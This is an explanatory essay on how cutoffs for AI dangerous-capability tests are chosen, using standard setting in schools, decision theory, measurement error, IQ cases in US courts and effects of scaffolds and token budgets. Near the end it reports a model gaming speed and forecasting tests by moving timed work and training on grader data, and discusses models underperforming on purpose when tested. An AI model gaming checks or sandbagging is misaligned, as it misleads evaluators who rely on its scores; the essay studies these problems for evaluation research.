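The cutoff also depends on who sets it. In North Carolina, panels of teachers, administrators and counsellors each set passing scores for the same tests. On the mathematics test, 14.4% of students would have failed under the most lenient panel's passing score and 71.1% under the strictest panel's.

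One way to choose a cutoff is to use several methods and have another panel weigh the results. Kentucky did this for 18 school tests. On its elementary reading test, the cutoffs from the three methods classed 15.3%, 29.4% and 56.5% of pupils as proficient or better. The final panel recommended a cutoff that put 57.2% in that group, slightly above all three. The final choice was still a judgement, but anyone could see how far it departed from each method's result.

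### Whether passing scores are arbitrary

The education researcher Gene Glass thought that such disagreements discredited the whole practice. In a 1978 article he charged that every attempt to set a standard either was "blatantly arbitrary" or rested on arbitrary premises. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) had made the same argument two years earlier. Part of his evidence was a study in which the same eight judges applied two methods to one professional examination. The first method set the passing score at 69% correct and the second at 46%. Glass estimated that about 7% of candidates would pass under the first and 63% under the second.

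Glass also objected to the idea of minimal competence. Skill ranges continuously from none to excellence, and he saw no point at which people become able to do a job. Whatever minimum typing speed someone set for secretaries, others could find successful secretaries who typed more slowly. The same objection applies to AI. A model that solves 29 challenges is hardly less dangerous than one that solves 30, and a skilled attacker may get more out of the weaker model than a novice gets out of the stronger one.

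Glass recommended judging change instead, because people can usually agree that a result is better or worse than the last one even if they can't agree on what is good enough. Developers do something similar when they compare a new model with an older one that they consider safe. But Glass admitted that someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable. For AI, there is also a risk that small increases can add up. If each of five successive models solves two more challenges than the last, and the developer finds each increase too small to matter, the fifth solves ten more than the model whose safety the developer originally assessed.

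The usual reply, which James Popham made in 1978, is that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law. On this view, a passing score is legitimate if qualified people reached it by a rational procedure that they set out beforehand and can explain. Cizek and colleagues write that specialists now widely accept that no boundary exists before the procedure sets one.

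Another reply appeals to the purpose of passing scores. According to Dorn's *Cut scores and democracy*, both Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven justified cutoffs by their use in improving education, not by their technical merits. Linn distinguishes uses that need a cutoff from those that don't. A licensing board has to decide whether to license a doctor, whereas a school system can report its pupils' progress without calling anyone proficient. Releasing a model is more like licensing, since the developer has to decide whether to release it even if no score marks a natural boundary.

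These replies rebut the charge that cutoffs are capricious, but they don't rebut Glass's evidence, because another careful panel might well have chosen a quite different number. They also apply only to cutoffs whose makers explain them. The 1999 edition of the American testing profession's standards, which Cizek and colleagues quote, says that organisations should clearly document the rationale and procedures behind a cutoff. Anthropic's uplift cutoff of 2.8 does not meet this standard, because the company has not published how it derived the number.

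### How the cutoff affects trends and gaps

A cutoff can also distort what people conclude about groups. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made American states report the share of pupils who were "proficient", but each state set its own standard. According to Linn, states' starting shares for fourth-grade reading ranged from 13.6% in California to 77.5% in Colorado. On the 2002 national reading test, the proficient share ranged only from 14% to 47% across states. Colorado counted its "partially proficient" pupils as proficient under the law, which penalised schools that missed their targets.

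Ho (2008), in *The problem with "proficiency"*, showed that moving the cutoff within a single test can also change the size of trends in the percentage of proficient students and of gaps between groups. It can even turn a narrowing gap into a widening one.

The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose ten open-weight models score 10, 14, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 23, 25 and 29 on a 40-challenge test, and ten closed models each score 6 points more than their open counterparts. A year later, each of the 20 has a successor that scores 4 points more. These are the shares of models that reach two possible cutoffs:

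| Cutoff | Open, first year | Closed, first year | Gap | Open, second year | Closed, second year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 30 | 0% | 20% | 20 points | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

Every model improved by 4 points, so the gap in scores between open and closed models stayed at 6. Yet open models appear to be catching up quickly if the cutoff is 22 and falling behind if it is 30. The share of a group above a cutoff rises fastest when many of its members are just below it. In the first year, many open models were just below 22 and many closed models were just below 30.

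Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, found that such contradictions arise easily even when whole groups shift up or down, and recommended publishing fuller displays of the data. *Estimating Achievement Gaps* describes a correction that converts each percentage into standard deviations, for cases where both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. For example, shares of 84% and 50% are one standard deviation apart, as are shares of 16% and 2.3%. With only a few models in each group, nobody can check this assumption about the distributions, so publishing all the scores is safer.

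A government that wants to know how quickly dangerous abilities are spreading has more use for these percentages than a developer, who doesn't need them to decide whether to deploy a single model.

### How AI developers choose their numbers

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) says that a developer can derive a threshold from a level of unacceptable risk or from a baseline, such as what attackers can already do without the model. It says the threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and closely connected to the threat, and that experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it. It therefore advises settling disputes about the threshold while designing the test, before anyone has seen the results.

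Many published cutoffs are round figures, such as the 50% and 80% that Anthropic used in its virology tasks and its trial of bioweapons planning. Anthropic chose the lower figure in that trial because low-scoring plans would probably get several key steps wrong. This explains why a low score is reassuring, but not why the line is at 50% instead of 40% or 60%. Glass called a similar habit in schools "counting backwards from 100%", in which a teacher starts from a perfect score and subtracts however much feels right to allow for mistakes.

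Other cutoffs are based on how well human experts perform. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the model's ability to design biological sequences with that of top performers in the American labour market, and found that it nearly matched leading experts. The company chose such a high baseline because the test concerned novel weapons. Its lower threshold, for known weapons, already requires a model to give the sort of guidance a typical expert could, so using typical experts again would have made the two thresholds the same.

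An expert baseline is easy to understand, and it shows that people can do the task. But "expert level" can cover a wide range. If ten experts solved between 12 and 34 of 40 challenges, with a median of 22, a model that solved 26 would be above the median expert but well below the best. Matching experts on a test also doesn't show how much harm a model could do, because a model with average skill might be more dangerous than a brilliant specialist if thousands of people can consult it at any hour.

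The baseline can also change over time. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when, it notes, AI models were much less capable. A baseline of the best tools available today would include other AI models. Each new model might then add little to what its predecessors offered, even if together they had helped attackers a great deal.

Some cutoffs depend mainly on expert judgement. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can "significantly help" certain teams. The company acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met the literal wording by making people more productive. It interpreted the threshold as requiring a much larger effect, like that of constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview found it strong at synthesising published research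 but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, and Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold. The company's interpretation is sensible, but it had to explain what the threshold meant in the same document that reported the results, which Gekker and colleagues advise against.

Anthropic also relied on comparisons with earlier models. It found Mythos Preview more capable than them at tasks relevant to known weapons, but "effectively similar" for its overall assessment of risk. It had already judged the risk from those models to be very low with safeguards in place, so it needed no new cutoff.

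### A cutoff based on the costs of mistakes

Decision theory starts with how bad a wrong decision would be, which none of the methods above directly takes into account. Suppose a developer can either release a model freely or restrict it, and let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting a safe model causes a loss C1, such as useful research that doesn't get done, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss C2. For simplicity, assume correct decisions cause no loss.

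If the developer restricts the model, the decision is a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If the developer releases it, the expected cost is p × C2. Restricting is therefore better when

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives p × (C1 + C2) > C1, so the developer should restrict the model when

p > C1/(C1 + C2)

If a needless restriction costs $10 million and a missed danger costs $990 million, the cutoff is a 1% probability that the model is dangerous. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so $1 million and $99 million give the same cutoff. If safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, restricting a dangerous model saves $495 million instead of $990 million, and the cutoff rises to about 2%.

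If a missed danger is as bad as a needless restriction, the line is 50%, which is also the usual choice in the contrasting groups method. In the example with 100 models, that put the cutoff at a score of about 28. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the line is 10% and the cutoff falls to about 20. At 99 times as bad, the cutoff falls to about 14. With the same test results, a model that solved 26 challenges would be unrestricted only in the first case.

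The rule requires a calibrated probability of danger, and a developer needs evidence from outside the test to get one. A score of 65% on Cybench is not a 65% chance of danger, and knowing that one model is more dangerous than another doesn't show whether either model's probability of danger is above 1%. Suppose a developer's estimates rank every model correctly, but 4% of the models estimated at 0.8% turn out to be dangerous. The developer would release these models because 0.8% is below the 1% cutoff. If the loss is 99 for releasing a dangerous model and 1 for restricting a safe one, the expected loss per model is 3.96 for release and 0.96 for restriction.

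A probability as low as 1% is also hard to check. None of the 20 models in the lowest range completed the simulated attack, but that result would not be very surprising even if the true rate were 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, testers would need about 300 models with no successes. The data therefore had very little effect on the cutoff of 14, which comes mostly from where the line between the ranges was drawn.

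How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement, which was Glass's objection to the method. He asked how anyone would weigh failing a student who would have graduated from college against passing one who later drops out. People would answer differently, so he thought the method only moved the arbitrary choice to a later step. Weighing a delayed medicine against a small chance of an epidemic is harder still. A company that loses revenue by restricting a model may also weigh the errors differently from the people whom an attack would harm. Gekker and colleagues mention that needless restrictions may also lead people to stop trusting the tests and ignore them when a real danger appears.

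But however a developer chooses a cutoff, the choice implies a judgement about how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless restriction. A developer that knowingly releases a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous is acting as if a missed danger were at most 19 times as bad as a needless restriction. Outsiders can use the formula to work out that figure and dispute it.

The exact harm from each kind of error would matter less if the probability of danger rose sharply at one score. Suppose it were 2% for models that solve 29 challenges and 40% for those that solve 30. A cutoff of 30 would then be right whether a missed danger was twice as bad as a needless restriction or 40 times as bad. Glass accepted that a sharp change like this could justify a cutoff, but he expected such changes to be rare in education. Testers could run more of their slow, realistic tests on models near the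 proposed cutoff to investigate whether any dangerous capability shows such a change.

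## Measurement error near the cutoff

No matter how carefully a developer chooses a cutoff, a model's score could have been different with other tasks, another run or another grader. These differences hardly matter when a model scores 10% against a cutoff of 50%, but when it scores 40%, they can determine whether it reaches the cutoff.

### What a score of 20 out of 50 rules out

Suppose a developer wants to rule out that a model can solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. Nobody can run every such task, so the developer picks 50, and the model solves 20. The observed rate is 40%. The true rate is the share the model would solve across all tasks of that kind, and the standard error is the typical gap between the two. For n independent tasks and an observed rate p,

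standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate gives an upper bound that lies above the true rate about 95% of the time. Here the bound is about 51%, so a score of 40% does not rule out a true rate of 50%. One can also see this directly, since a model that really solves half of such tasks would solve 20 or fewer out of 50 about 10% of the time.

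If the model had solved 80 of 200 tasks, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the upper bound about 46%, which would rule out 50%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that task results are independent, but test designers often write families of related tasks. Suppose the 50 tasks form ten families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, the standard error is 12 points, and the upper bound rises to 60%.

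### What repeated runs can fix

The 7-point standard error reflects both which tasks the developer happened to pick and whether the model happened to solve each one on the attempt that counted. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of solving each of 25 tasks and a 10% chance on each of the other 25. If the developer runs every task ten times and averages the results, the standard error falls from 6.9 points to 4.6. With the same average of 40%, the upper bound is then about 47.5%, below the cutoff. More runs would barely reduce the error further, because the choice of tasks alone contributes 4.2 points.

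Repeated runs help less when a model solves some tasks every time and others never. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's tasks all had the same result in 83% of cases, which suggests that this is common. When this happens, the developer needs new tasks, which are much more expensive than new runs.

### Disagreement among graders

A program can check whether a model found a hidden string of text, but someone has to judge a written plan. Suppose two experts grade the same 100 answers. Each passes 40, and they disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but two graders who each passed 40% of the answers at random would already agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

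α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.10/0.48 ≈ 0.79

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two experts each passed five of the 100 answers, with none in common, they would agree on the other 90, but alpha would be slightly below zero. Successes at dangerous tasks may be rare, so a high percentage of agreement can be misleading.

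*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for any scoring that gates deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting, 0.70 for other safety scoring, and 0.67 for exploratory work. The two experts in the example would narrowly miss the 0.80 minimum.

The 0.80 is the level Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends for drawing reliable conclusions. It also seems attainable, since two human annotators reached 0.835 on a similar coefficient in a study Caban cites. In the same study, a single AI grader reached 0.567 against the humans, and a simple search for matching text reached 0.049. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

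The proposal doesn't cover graders that apply a fixed rule, because there is no second grader to disagree with. Such a rule can be consistent and still wrong. Caban's example is a program that checks whether an answer to "What is the capital of France?" contains the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, so a score of 40% on that test would be weak evidence of any ability.

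Graders can also meet the standard for agreement and still put a model on opposite sides of a cutoff. Suppose a strict grader passes 41 of 100 answers, and a lenient one passes the same 41 and nine more. Alpha is about 0.82, but the model scores 41% with one grader and 50% with the other. If the nine disagreements had been split about evenly between the two directions, alpha would have been much the same, but the totals would have been nearly equal. A developer therefore needs to check the graders' totals as well as their agreement.

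Caban's own survey shows how demanding the standard is. Caban and three AI models coded all 55 papers. They reached an alpha of 0.834 on which coefficient each paper used, but only about 0.54 on whether the paper used it soundly, which is below even the exploratory minimum. Caban therefore gives a range of 61% to 84% for the survey's main estimate, that about 80% of the papers use agreement measures badly or not at all. When graders can't reach the minimum, Caban recommends defining more clearly what they are judging rather than lowering the minimum. That is sensible, but a developer with a finished model still has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

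### Margins below a cutoff

A developer can allow for sampling error by releasing a model without extra safeguards only if it scores well below the cutoff. The table shows how three such rules would work on a test of 50 independent tasks if the developer wants to catch models with a true rate of 50% or more.

| Release if the model solves | Chance of releasing a model with a true rate of 50% | Chance of restricting one with a true rate of 40% | Chance of restricting one with a true rate of 30% |
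|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 44% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 20 or fewer | 10% | 44% | 5% |
| 18 or fewer | 3% | 66% | 14% |

With no margin, the developer would release almost half of the models exactly at the cutoff. With a margin of seven tasks, it would release only 3% of them but restrict two thirds of the models with a true rate of 40%. The best rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

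Using more tasks can reduce both errors. If a developer tests models on 200 tasks and releases those that solve 87 or fewer, it would release about 4% of models with a true success rate of 50% and restrict only about 14% of models with a true rate of 40%. The release limit is then 6.5 percentage points below 50%, instead of 14, so a margin that suits one test may be needlessly wide or too narrow for another.

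The margin also offers less protection if the developer can keep testing until the model passes. Under the strictest rule in the table, a model with a true rate of 50% has a 3% chance of passing one test, but about a 15% chance of passing at least one of five tests with fresh tasks. The developer should therefore decide before testing how many tests to run and how to combine the results.

A margin based on the standard error covers only random error. If a lenient grader adds five points to every score, or weak elicitation lowers every score by twenty, adding more tasks will shrink the standard error but won't correct the bias.

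### Florida's IQ cutoff

American courts have argued for more than a decade over how to treat a score close to a cutoff. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, and left the states to work out how to identify them. Clinicians look for low intellectual functioning, difficulty coping with daily life, and onset before adulthood. Florida required an IQ of 70 or less to meet the first criterion. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so 70 is about two standard deviations below the mean.

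Florida sentenced Freddie Lee Hall to death for murder. He had taken nine IQ tests over 40 years. The sentencing court excluded two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left seven between 71 and 80. Florida's courts treated any score above 70 as final, so Hall could not use other evidence, such as school records or testimony about his childhood, to show that he was intellectually disabled.

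The Supreme Court in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) rejected this rule by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion found two faults in it. Florida treated the score as conclusive when experts would consider other evidence, and it ignored the test's standard error of measurement. This is the typical gap between a person's score and the score that repeated testing would average to. Psychologists calculate it as

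standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.98, it is about 2.1 points, close to the 2.16 that the opinion gives for a common adult IQ test. Kennedy wrote that a score of 71 generally reflects a range from 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number", he wrote. The Court did not replace 70 with another cutoff. It required courts to hear other evidence when a score falls within the margin of error.

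In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the majority had confused measurement error with the burden of proof. Florida could require a defendant to show that he was more likely than not to have an IQ of 70 or less. If someone scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or less is about 17%. For a score of 74, it is about 2.5%. Alito also pointed out that the standard error differs between tests, and that a fixed allowance of five points was more than twice the error on Hall's latest test. He argued that Florida already allowed for error by letting defendants take several tests.

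The point about fixed allowances is right, and it applies equally to AI tests of different lengths. The burden-of-proof argument is weaker, because the Supreme Court majority held only that the inquiry could not end with the score, not that a 2.5% chance was enough to win. On repeated testing, the majority answered that a flaw in the test, or in how people administer it, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly. Alito replied that by this reasoning even scores of 90 or 100 would prove nothing.

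### One person with several scores

In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court reviewed a Texas appeals court decision that relied on two of Bobby James Moore's IQ scores, 74 and 78. The error range for the 74 ran from 69 to 79. The Texas court disregarded the lower part of that range, reasoning that Moore's real ability was probably higher because he had a history of academic failure and had seemed depressed when he took the test. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that other sources of error could not narrow the test's own error range. Because that range reached 70, the Texas court had to consider how Moore functioned in daily life.

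Neither case settled how to combine several scores, a question that *Hamm v. Smith* raised. Joseph Clifton Smith, on death row in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had taken five IQ tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. With a standard error of 3, the 72 could mean an IQ as low as 69. A federal trial court called it a close case, considered Smith's difficulties in daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed. In 2024 the Supreme Court asked the appeals court to clarify whether it had relied only on the lower end of the lowest score or had weighed all the evidence. The appeals court said it had done the latter, and the Supreme Court took the case again.

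On 21 May 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The unsigned order gave no reasons and left in place the lower court's ruling, which spared Smith from execution, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner’s life* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Court has not resolved whether and how states may consider multiple scores.

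The order gave no reasons, but some justices gave theirs in separate opinions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. All the parties accepted that the Constitution prescribes no single formula, nobody had argued for one in the lower courts, and none of the three experts had combined Smith's scores mathematically. She thought the Court should not choose between statistical methods on that record, especially as experts disagree about them.

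Alito dissented again, and three other Justices joined all or part of his opinion. He argued that courts need guidance and described three acceptable methods: a composite score, the median when the scores' 95% ranges overlap, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Smith's median was 74. Alito called it indefensible to rely on the lower end of the lowest score's range, since a person's true IQ is more likely to be near the middle of a range than at its edge.

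Alito's statistical objection is sound. Suppose a person meets a cutoff of 70 if any one of their IQ scores, minus one standard error, is 70 or less. If their true IQ is 76 and each test has a standard error of 3, they have about a 16% chance of scoring 73 or less on one test, and about a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five tests. They could therefore reach the cutoff by taking more tests.

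But whether a composite score alone was enough to reject Smith's claim could depend on the assumed correlation between the tests. Smith's five scores averaged 74.6. Averages of five tests vary less across the population than single scores do, so an average that low is rarer than a single score that low. To convert the average to the IQ scale, its distance from 100 is divided by √((1 + 4r)/5), where r is the correlation between the tests. If r is 0.8, the composite is 72.3. With a standard error of 3 on each test and independent errors, its 95% range is about 69.4 to 75.2, which includes 70. If r is 0.9, the composite is 73.5 and the range is about 70.8 to 76.3, which is entirely above 70.

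### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

The most useful idea for AI developers from *Hall* is that a score close to the cutoff should lead to more evidence instead of an automatic decision. For a model that solves 20 of 50 tasks, the developer could run new tasks, a trial with human participants or a simulated attack. *Moore* suggests that a developer who suspects a high score was partly luck, or came from a few unusually easy tasks, should test that suspicion before using it to narrow the range. Kennedy's warning about repeated flaws applies strongly to AI because a developer can run the same faulty test a thousand times.

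AI testing is easier in other respects. People remember earlier IQ tests and get better with practice, but a developer can start every run with a fresh copy of the model. Each side in Smith's case hired an expert to give him one new IQ test, whereas a developer can give a model hundreds of new tasks if it is willing to pay for them.

However, developers lack much of what the courts could rely on. Publishers of IQ tests report the standard error for different age groups, and a score of 70 has a fixed meaning relative to the population. AI models have no comparable population, and a new set of dangerous tasks may have no published error. A low IQ is also part of the definition of intellectual disability, whereas solving half of a set of hacking tasks is only a sign that a model might be dangerous. The courts could also look at decades of Smith's life to see how he functioned outside the test,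 but a model has no such history before release.

Another difference is that the irreversible mistake follows from wrongly placing someone above 70 in the death-penalty cases, but from wrongly placing a model below the cutoff with AI. *Hall* gives the benefit of the doubt to a defendant who scores slightly above 70, and the same concern for irreversible harm would deny it to a model that scores slightly below its cutoff.

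### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The uplift trial and other tests were inconclusive, and Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the standard's protections.

Anthropic's policy at the time allowed ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far below" the capability thresholds. This condition works like a margin, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model is safe enough for them. But Anthropic did not define "sufficiently far" with a number, so an outsider could not calculate how low Opus 4 would have had to score.

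The new safeguards included classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The company had expected since its previous model that it might soon need such measures. It said that using them early gave it a chance to refine them. It also said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded the model had not passed the threshold.

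If the safeguards were unnecessary, adding them did fairly little harm and could be reversed. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might occasionally affect legitimate questions, and expected them to add only moderately to the cost of running the model. It could still release and sell access to Opus 4. A company would find it much harder to act on the same doubtful evidence if the policy required it to withhold the model or stop training, because a false alarm would then do far more harm.

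## Whether a cutoff keeps its meaning as models and tests change

Random error averages out over enough tasks, but a model's score can also change because testers run the model differently. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, a model speeds up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on AI chips. Anthropic counted a 200-fold speed-up as 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 190-fold with the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, but passed both cutoffs with an experimental scaffold, reaching 427-fold.

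A capability score measures a model together with its tools, prompts and computing budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a hacking test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecast that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on a test of software repairs with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation, so whether it crossed a 50% cutoff would depend on the elicitation.

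Smaller details of how a test is run can also change the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scored 90% on a test of social bias when it saw the answer options and 99% on the same questions without them. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million. It reran its AI research tests on Opus 4.6 and updated the scores, but none of its conclusions changed.

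### How much a larger budget adds

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has studied the computing budget most closely. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking tests in which each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

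AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget added the same amount, about 5.4 points, the model would cross a 20% cutoff at roughly 14 million tokens. Testers would then rule out the capability if they stopped at 10 million tokens but not if they continued to 20 million. The larger budget isn't very expensive, since an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10.

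Time horizons depend on the token budget in the same way. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so the models would exceed an 8-hour cutoff only with the larger budget. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so forecasts of when models will reach the cutoff depend on the budget too.

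Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

The gains are much smaller on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow:

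| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
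| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software tests already had large budgets, which partly explains their small gains. On HealthBench, though, a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. Models also varied widely around the averages, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The two oldest models stopped improving early there, while later ones generally kept gaining. A cutoff that testers set at a small budget can therefore miss more of what models can do as new ones come out.

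Scores also depend on the rules for submitting answers. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and, on most tests, counted a task as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without it. The relevant figure depends on the attack. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks.

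An attacker could also spend 50 million tokens on 25 short attempts instead of one long one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 72% chance that at least one succeeded. But a 5% average success rate could also mean that the model always solves the same one task in twenty and never the others, in which case further attempts would add nothing. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, splitting the budget helped most with questions that the model answered without tools, and least with tasks in an environment that keeps its state, such as a terminal.

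### Which budget a cutoff should assume

One company's framework says that the resources for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this passage, gives the company 75% for it and calls for more detail about those resources. The detail matters because a test that rules out a capability at $10 an attempt may be good evidence about a petty criminal but weak evidence about a state. The evidence also weakens as token prices fall over time, because a 90% drop would let the same criminal buy ten times as many tokens for the same money.

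Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, since nobody can show that a better scaffold or more training wouldn't produce a higher score. For misuse, they accept that it may be enough for testers to be better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. Testers may have an advantage if they can use versions without safety training or train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose most of that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then do the same and have years to improve their methods.

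Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can become outdated. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, outside testers found that an early snapshot could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial system within the token limit, though its performance was still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer checkpoint of the model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, one of which also targets an industrial control system.

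As a partial solution, AISI looks for a minimum informative budget by raising the token budget until a model stops reaching harder tasks. A failure at that point reflects the model's ability more than the budget limit. To compare model generations, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model over the same wide range of budgets. A developer who wants a fixed cutoff could then write it as "20% at 50 million tokens per attempt, with this scaffold", and would have to justify the score, the budget and the scaffold.

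### Leaked tasks and shortcuts

A model may have seen a task and its solution in training. Suppose a model would solve 65% of Cybench's 40 challenges, or 26, without having seen any solutions. If solutions to 12 of them leaked into its training data and it solves all 12, its expected score rises to 12 + 0.65 × 28 = 30.2, just above the cutoff of 30.

This error makes a model seem more dangerous than it is, but it can also hide an increase in danger when a developer compares a new model with an older one. If the older model was trained on the leaked solutions and the developer removed them from the new model's training data, the new model could be clearly more capable and still get the same score.

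Leaks also change what a test measures. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in code. If the flaw was in the training data, the task tests whether the model can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can discover a new one. Letting the model search the web has a similar effect. Testers can turn off internet access, but then the test no longer resembles a real attack, because attackers can use the internet.

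The obvious remedy is to use unpublished tasks. Anthropic's test of biological sequence design, for example, uses data that its partner Dyno Therapeutics has never published. But a capable model may still find a way to score well without doing the work. In a test of how much it could speed up some training code, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the data that the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected runs, and people checked each of the highest scores.

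### Models that recognise a test or underperform

A model might also recognise that it is being tested for a dangerous ability and deliberately do badly. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a developer could then choose safeguards that are too weak. Training the model on similar tasks can bring out a hidden ability, but only if people have examples to train it on, and there may be none for a skill that no person has.

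Refusals are a more ordinary cause of low scores. Anthropic found that its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on known biological weapons were prone to refusals, so it took several scores from an earlier version without safety training. Even models without safety training occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic doubts that this significantly affected its conclusions. Anthropic also monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found no deliberate underperformance.

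If a model can solve 32 of 40 challenges but holds back on four of those 32, it scores 28, below a cutoff of 30. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem if the model held back every time. A developer also can't count on leaked tasks to offset the lost points, because the same model may gain two points from them and lose eight by refusing.

### Training aimed at the test

Without cheating or any leak of the test, a developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks much like those in the test. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, found it much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 at a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR thought it plausible that the models' training had targeted similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, which require more judgement.

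The model was better at the contest, but a cutoff based on contest scores would be useful only if models that do well at the contest also tend to be good at AI research in general. That may have been true of the models testers had in mind when they set the cutoff, but it may no longer be true once developers train models for the contest. Developers can check whether it still holds by testing a model on new tasks that require the same ability in a different form, preferably written after the model has finished training.

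### Tests that the strongest models exhaust

By April 2026, Anthropic had run its strongest model, Mythos Preview, on 35 of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges, and the model had solved every one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative enough about the best models. Its September system card for Mythos 5.1 reports results from four other hacking tests and leaves Cybench out.

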